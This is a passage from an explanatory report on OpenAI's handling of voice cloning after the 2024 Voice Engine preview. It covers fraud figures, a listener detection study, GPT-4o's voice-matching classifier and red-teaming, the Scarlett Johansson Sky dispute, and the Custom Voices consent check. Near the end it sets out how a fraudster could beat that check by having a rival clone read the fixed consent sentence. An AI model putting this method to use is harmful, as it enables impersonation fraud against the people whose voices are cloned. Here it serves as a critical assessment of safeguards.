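Campaigners quote the $3.5 billion figure most often, and the Consumer Federation of America used it against Speechify. According to the FTC (2026), losses rose by nearly 20% in a year, across more than a million reports. But reports of government imposters grew partly because of a wave of text messages about unpaid road tolls, which involve no voice. The agency gives no figure for AI or cloned voices.

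The $5 million figure for distress scams comes closest to measuring voice-cloning fraud. It is well under 1% of the AI total, and PPC Land and SecureWorld's *FBI* don't make clear whether every case involved a cloned voice. Cloned voices are also used in some investment, romance and business frauds, but the FBI does not separate them from other uses of AI.

These figures could be too low or too high. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, and many victims never realise it was used. But others may mistake a human imitation for a clone. Criminals were pretending to be grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, using only rough imitations, and a frightened person on a poor line may hear the voice they expect. One Consumer Reports member in New York told the organisation that a bank teller had warned of a scam, but "I did not believe her as I was sure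 it was my grandson's voice". Without a recording, there is no way to tell whether that voice was a clone or a good actor.

In some individual cases, the amount stolen is better established than the use of voice cloning. Hassan's letters describe a New York man who went to prison in 2025 for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said the callers had used AI to imitate their relatives. The letters also list much larger thefts from businesses. In one of them, in 2020, thieves took $35 million after a cloned voice deceived a bank manager in Hong Kong, more than two years before OpenAI developed Voice Engine.

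### Whether listeners can tell

*People are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (who also criticised OpenAI's preview), suggests that existing clones were already good. If they had been poor, a better model from OpenAI could have made fraud much easier. The researchers cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs and played the clones to listeners alongside real recordings.

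Listeners who heard a real voice and its clone judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a single clip was real, they correctly identified AI voices only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A cloned voice could be harder or easier to detect on a phone call than in this test. The listeners knew that some of the voices were fake, while a parent who picks up the phone does not, and has to judge the voice over a noisy line while hearing a frightening story. But the listeners were judging strangers, and a parent knows a child's voice far better. If people already accept four clones in five as the real speaker, even a perfect model could fool them at most one more time in five on this test.

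### What a release through OpenAI would have added

All this shows that OpenAI's decision didn't keep voice cloning out of criminals' hands, but not that a release would have been harmless. Frauds committed with ElevenLabs can't show how many more people would have tried cloning if the option had appeared in ChatGPT, because people who never looked for a tool don't appear in court records or complaint figures.

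Releasing Voice Engine would probably have added little to the harm done by organised fraudsters, who already had several services with weak checks and convincing clones. The effect on people acting on impulse is less certain. In Maryland, a high school athletic director reportedly used cloning tools to make a recording of his principal apparently insulting Black and Jewish people, after the two had discussed the director's poor performance at work. Brookman cites the case as an example of harm to someone who isn't famous. It also shows that a person with a grudge could find a cloning tool without OpenAI's help, though for each person who did, several others may never have thought of it.

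Better data could help answer this, and the companies hold much of it. Hassan asked ElevenLabs how many users it had banned for scams, how many people had tried to clone voices without permission, and how often it stopped them before they had a clone. One company's refusal would matter a great deal if most attempts came from new customers who gave up after being blocked once, and much less if they came mainly from people who returned under other names or had already used rival services.

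Investigators could also record which tool made each fake. The security company Pindrop traced the Biden audio to ElevenLabs within days, but the public fraud figures don't list the tools used. A separate FBI count of cloned-voice cases would help, especially if it began before a large consumer service opened cloning to everyone. Researchers could then compare reports from before and after the launch, and check whether the service had led to more fraud or fraudsters had only switched to it from another tool.

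## What OpenAI did after the preview

OpenAI announced custom voices made from recordings nearly 21 months after the March 2024 preview, and still sells them only to customers it approves. It requires a recording of the speaker's consent, as it had proposed at the preview. Its guide to making custom voices does not mention the other safeguard it had called for, a no-go voice list.

### GPT-4o and unauthorised voices

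Outside testers were already testing OpenAI's next voice model when the company previewed Voice Engine. GPT-4o, announced on 13 May 2024, handles text, images and sound in a single neural network, so it can take a spoken question and reply in speech. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks, more than 100 outside "red teamers" (people who try to make a model misbehave) tested it from early March to late June.

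OpenAI also trained GPT-4o to imitate a voice from an audio sample in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. The company wrote that letting users supply the sample would create dangers "very similar" to those of Voice Engine. In June 2024 it therefore promised to restrict GPT-4o to preset voices recorded by professional actors.

OpenAI could limit which voices Voice Engine imitated by refusing other people's samples. This was harder with GPT-4o because it takes the user's speech as input. In rare cases during testing, it unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which a ban on uploading samples could not have prevented.

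OpenAI responded by using the preset voices in the model's training examples and by building a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while GPT-4o is speaking and cuts it off if it doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, the classifier caught every meaningful departure from the preset voice (a recall of 1.0). About one alarm in 25 was false in English, and about one in 20 in other languages (precision of 0.96 and 0.95). A false alarm ends a legitimate conversation, and OpenAI acknowledged that this happened more often than necessary in languages other than English.

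The perfect score is weaker evidence than it sounds because OpenAI ran the test itself and didn't report how many clips it used or what counted as a "meaningful" departure. Still, it published error rates that outsiders could question, whereas its guide to the later consent check includes none.

OpenAI kept using Voice Engine internally. It had the tool read written test questions aloud to GPT-4o in three preset voices and in 27 English voices from speakers in many countries. GPT-4o did slightly worse with the 27 voices than with the preset ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

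### The Sky dispute

Arguments about consent continued after OpenAI restricted GPT-4o to preset voices. On 20 May 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*, objected that Sky, one of ChatGPT's five voices, was "eerily similar" to her own. Grantham-Philips (2024), in *Scarlett Johansson says she’s ‘shocked, angered and in disbelief’*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Johansson in September 2023 to lend her voice to ChatGPT, but she declined. He approached her again days before the GPT-4o launch, and on launch day he posted the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew Sky after Johansson's lawyers asked how the company had made the voice.

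Altman replied that Sky's voice belonged to another actress, whom OpenAI had cast before he contacted Johansson, and that the company had never meant it to resemble Johansson's. He apologised for not communicating better. The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* supports this timeline with documents, recordings, and accounts from casting directors and the actress's agent, which all indicated that OpenAI had hired her months before Altman first approached Johansson. The agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film to her client. In the recordings the newspaper heard, the actress's natural voice sounded identical to Sky.

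OpenAI almost certainly didn't clone Johansson's voice, but ChatGPT's Sky voice did sound like her. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with the voices of about 600 professional actresses for NPR's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024). Johansson's voice was more similar to Sky than 98% of the other actresses' voices were, though the models often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as even closer.

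The other actress's consent might not have settled the matter in court either. In the 1980s Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to appear in its advertisements, and an American appeals court sided with Midler. A lawyer told The Washington Post that OpenAI would have to explain Altman's post and his approaches to Johansson.

The dispute shows how little people trusted OpenAI's assurances about consent by then. Many people immediately sided with Johansson. The consumer group Public Citizen called for a pause in OpenAI's product launches, and its president, Robert Weissman, concluded in *OpenAI’s Dust-Up Over Scarlett Johansson’s Voice Proves Urgent Need for AI Regulations* that "AI corporations will not restrain themselves". OpenAI had consent from the start from the actress it had hired, but the public had no way to check. To make its case, the company had to show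 private records to a newspaper, while keeping her name secret for her safety.

Sky also shows that no-go voice lists are hard to draw up, because somebody has to decide how close to a famous voice is too close. A list strict enough to block Sky would have stopped a working actress from selling her natural voice, but a looser one would have allowed a voice that Johansson said her closest friends could not tell from hers.

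### Custom Voices for approved customers

In March 2025 OpenAI released new speech models for developers and again restricted them to preset voices. But it was now exploring ways to let developers "bring their own custom voices", according to its *Introducing next-generation audio models in the API* (2025).

The earliest dated record of Custom Voices as a product is a 15 December 2025 entry in OpenAI's *Changelog*, which announces support for "eligible customers". On 22 December, Salama (2025) announced "broader access" in *Updates for developers building with voice*. The word "broader" suggests that some customers already had the feature, which would fit the private tests OpenAI had run since late 2023, but Salama gave no earlier date.

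Salama presented Custom Voices as a way for organisations to speak to customers in a "unique brand voice", for instance through a customer support agent. The 2024 preview had featured patients and health workers, but he mentioned no medical use in his announcement. He said access was limited to eligible customers for safety reasons and told interested companies to contact OpenAI's sales team, but did not say what makes a customer eligible.

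OpenAI still restricted access to custom voices in September 2026. On the 10th, it opened GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time, to developers. Those who wanted a custom voice had to ask the sales team about eligibility, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). ChatGPT had received GPT-Live in July with a fixed set of predefined voices, IT Brief UK reported. OpenAI has therefore not released voice cloning to ChatGPT's general users, which is the release critics had most reason to fear.

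The restriction has mattered more since 2 November 2026, when OpenAI let every organisation using GPT-Live connect it to a phone number and use it to place outgoing calls.

### How the consent check works

According to OpenAI's guide, an approved customer needs two recordings of the same person. In the first, the speaker consents to OpenAI making a synthetic model of their voice by reading a fixed sentence that begins "I am the owner of this voice." OpenAI provides the sentence in 16 languages, and the check fails if the speaker departs from the script at all.

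The second recording is the sample the model copies. It can last up to 60 seconds, twice the limit in an earlier version of *Text to speech*. For use with GPT-Live, it must last at least ten seconds and contain five seconds of speech. OpenAI rejects the sample if the speaker doesn't match the one in the consent recording. Each organisation can make at most 20 voices this way.

Requiring a recording of the speaker reading OpenAI's consent sentence is an improvement on the tick box that several rivals relied on, because a fraudster can find a clip of almost anyone online, but probably not one of them reading that sentence.

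But a fraudster could make one with another company's cloning tool. The sentence is public and never changes, so the fraudster could have a clone of the victim's voice read it, then use the same clone for the sample. The two recordings would then match. OpenAI's guide describes no test of whether a living person is speaking, though the company may have checks it doesn't publish. For now the sales team's vetting probably provides much of the protection, and OpenAI would lose that if it opened the service to everyone.

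The sentence names OpenAI, but it also omits the customer and purpose the speaker is agreeing to, so an actor hired to read bedtime stories and one hired to collect debts would read the same words. A separate contract can cover this, but the check can't show whether one exists.

Lexi Bogan also could not have passed the check after her operation, a problem Jeff Harris had foreseen in 2024. The guide describes no exception for patients and recommends recording the sample in a quiet room with a professional microphone.

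### Voices made from a description

On 16 October 2026 OpenAI introduced a second way to make a voice and opened it to all customers of its API, the interface through which developers use its models in their own software. A developer describes a voice in writing, for example as a calm adult with an American accent and a smooth tone, and the service creates one. The developer doesn't need a recording or anyone's consent.

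| | Made from a recording | Made from a description |
|---|---|---|
| Who can make one | Approved customers | All API customers |
| Limit per organisation | 20 voices | 100 voices |
| Consent check | Fixed sentence and matching sample | None |
| Protection for prominent people | Speaker's consent; guide mentions no no-go voice list | Rule against imitation; guide mentions no no-go voice list |

This is not voice cloning, because the model has no recording to copy. A fraudster would struggle to use it to sound like somebody's grandson. A famous voice is a more likely target, since a user could keep adjusting the description until the result sounded close. OpenAI tells customers not to request imitations of named people or fictional characters. Its *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, also forbid using the feature to reproduce anyone's voice without consent.

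The same terms exclude these voices from OpenAI's promise to protect API customers against certain legal claims. A business whose voice drew a complaint like the one over Sky could therefore face a lawsuit without OpenAI's help.

### Whether Custom Voices is Voice Engine

OpenAI does not link Custom Voices to Voice Engine in Salama's announcement or in its guide. Its disclosures suggest that Custom Voices uses a different model. Salama wrote that Custom Voices worked better with the December 2025 version of gpt-4o-mini-tts, and OpenAI had said the original version of that model was built on GPT-4o mini. The company could still have reused parts of Voice Engine, or the data behind it, without saying so.

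OpenAI later began selling voice cloning, the ability it had withheld, to selected customers, but apparently through newer models rather than Voice Engine. Voice Engine itself may soon go out of commercial use. OpenAI plans to shut down tts-1 and tts-1-hd, the models it launched with its text-to-speech service in 2023, on 6 January 2027. Voice Engine powered that service at launch, though the shutdown notice doesn't mention it by name.

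### The two conditions of March 2024

OpenAI has met the first condition, a speaker consent check, at least formally. It is doubtful that it needed the long delay to do so. Descript and Resemble AI already required more than a tick box to confirm consent by early 2025, and OpenAI has not explained the delay.

There is much less evidence of the second, a no-go voice list. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) doesn't mention one either. Testers tried to make GPT-Live impersonate people and clone voices. OpenAI found that the model followed its policies on both by default, but published no figures. OpenAI could still be screening for prominent voices without announcing it. The guide refers customers to a supplemental agreement, which may contain further rules. ElevenLabs, by contrast, explains its list publicly in *What are No-Go Voices?*.

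OpenAI could fairly reply that it set these conditions for a "broad deployment" and that Custom Voices isn't one. That defence doesn't work for voices made from descriptions, which every API customer can create. These voices have no original speaker to ask for consent, so only the no-go list could apply to them. In March 2024 OpenAI did not exempt voices made without a recording from that list, but it documents only a rule for them, not a list.

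OpenAI's video generator, Sora, gives a reason to doubt that a rule is enough. People were supposed to control whether Sora could simulate them, but it depicted a celebrity without his permission, and in October 2025 OpenAI strengthened its protections for voices and likenesses (MacRumors, *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns*, 2025).

### The four steps urged on society

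In July 2025, well over a year after the preview, Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some financial institutions still used voice login, letting customers move large sums by speaking a set phrase. Five months later OpenAI announced Custom Voices, whose consent check also relies on a matching voice speaking a set phrase.

Legal protection of voices has advanced unevenly. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, signed eight days before the preview, extended the state's protection of a person's name and likeness to the voice, including AI imitations. US senators introduced the NO FAKES Act in 2024 and again in 2025 to create a similar right nationally. How far such rights should extend is still debatable. MacRumors reported that after Martin Luther King Jr.'s family complained about Sora, OpenAI let representatives of dead public figures ask it not to depict them, but also defended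 what it called "strong free speech interests" in such depictions.

Progress on public education is hard to measure. OpenAI requires developers to tell listeners that a voice is AI-generated, but fraudsters' victims won't get that disclosure. The Sky dispute may have taught more people about synthetic voices than the preview did. Awareness alone has limits because listeners often can't tell a cloned voice from a real one, so advice to hang up and call the person back is more useful than advice to listen carefully.

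Under OpenAI's terms, customers who make voices from descriptions now must not intentionally remove or alter the signs of AI origin that the company provides. The guide tells them to preserve "any" watermark or identifying data, but it doesn't guarantee that every clip contains one or explain how a bank or a journalist could check. Someone answering a phone call has no practical way to look for a watermark before deciding whether to believe the voice.
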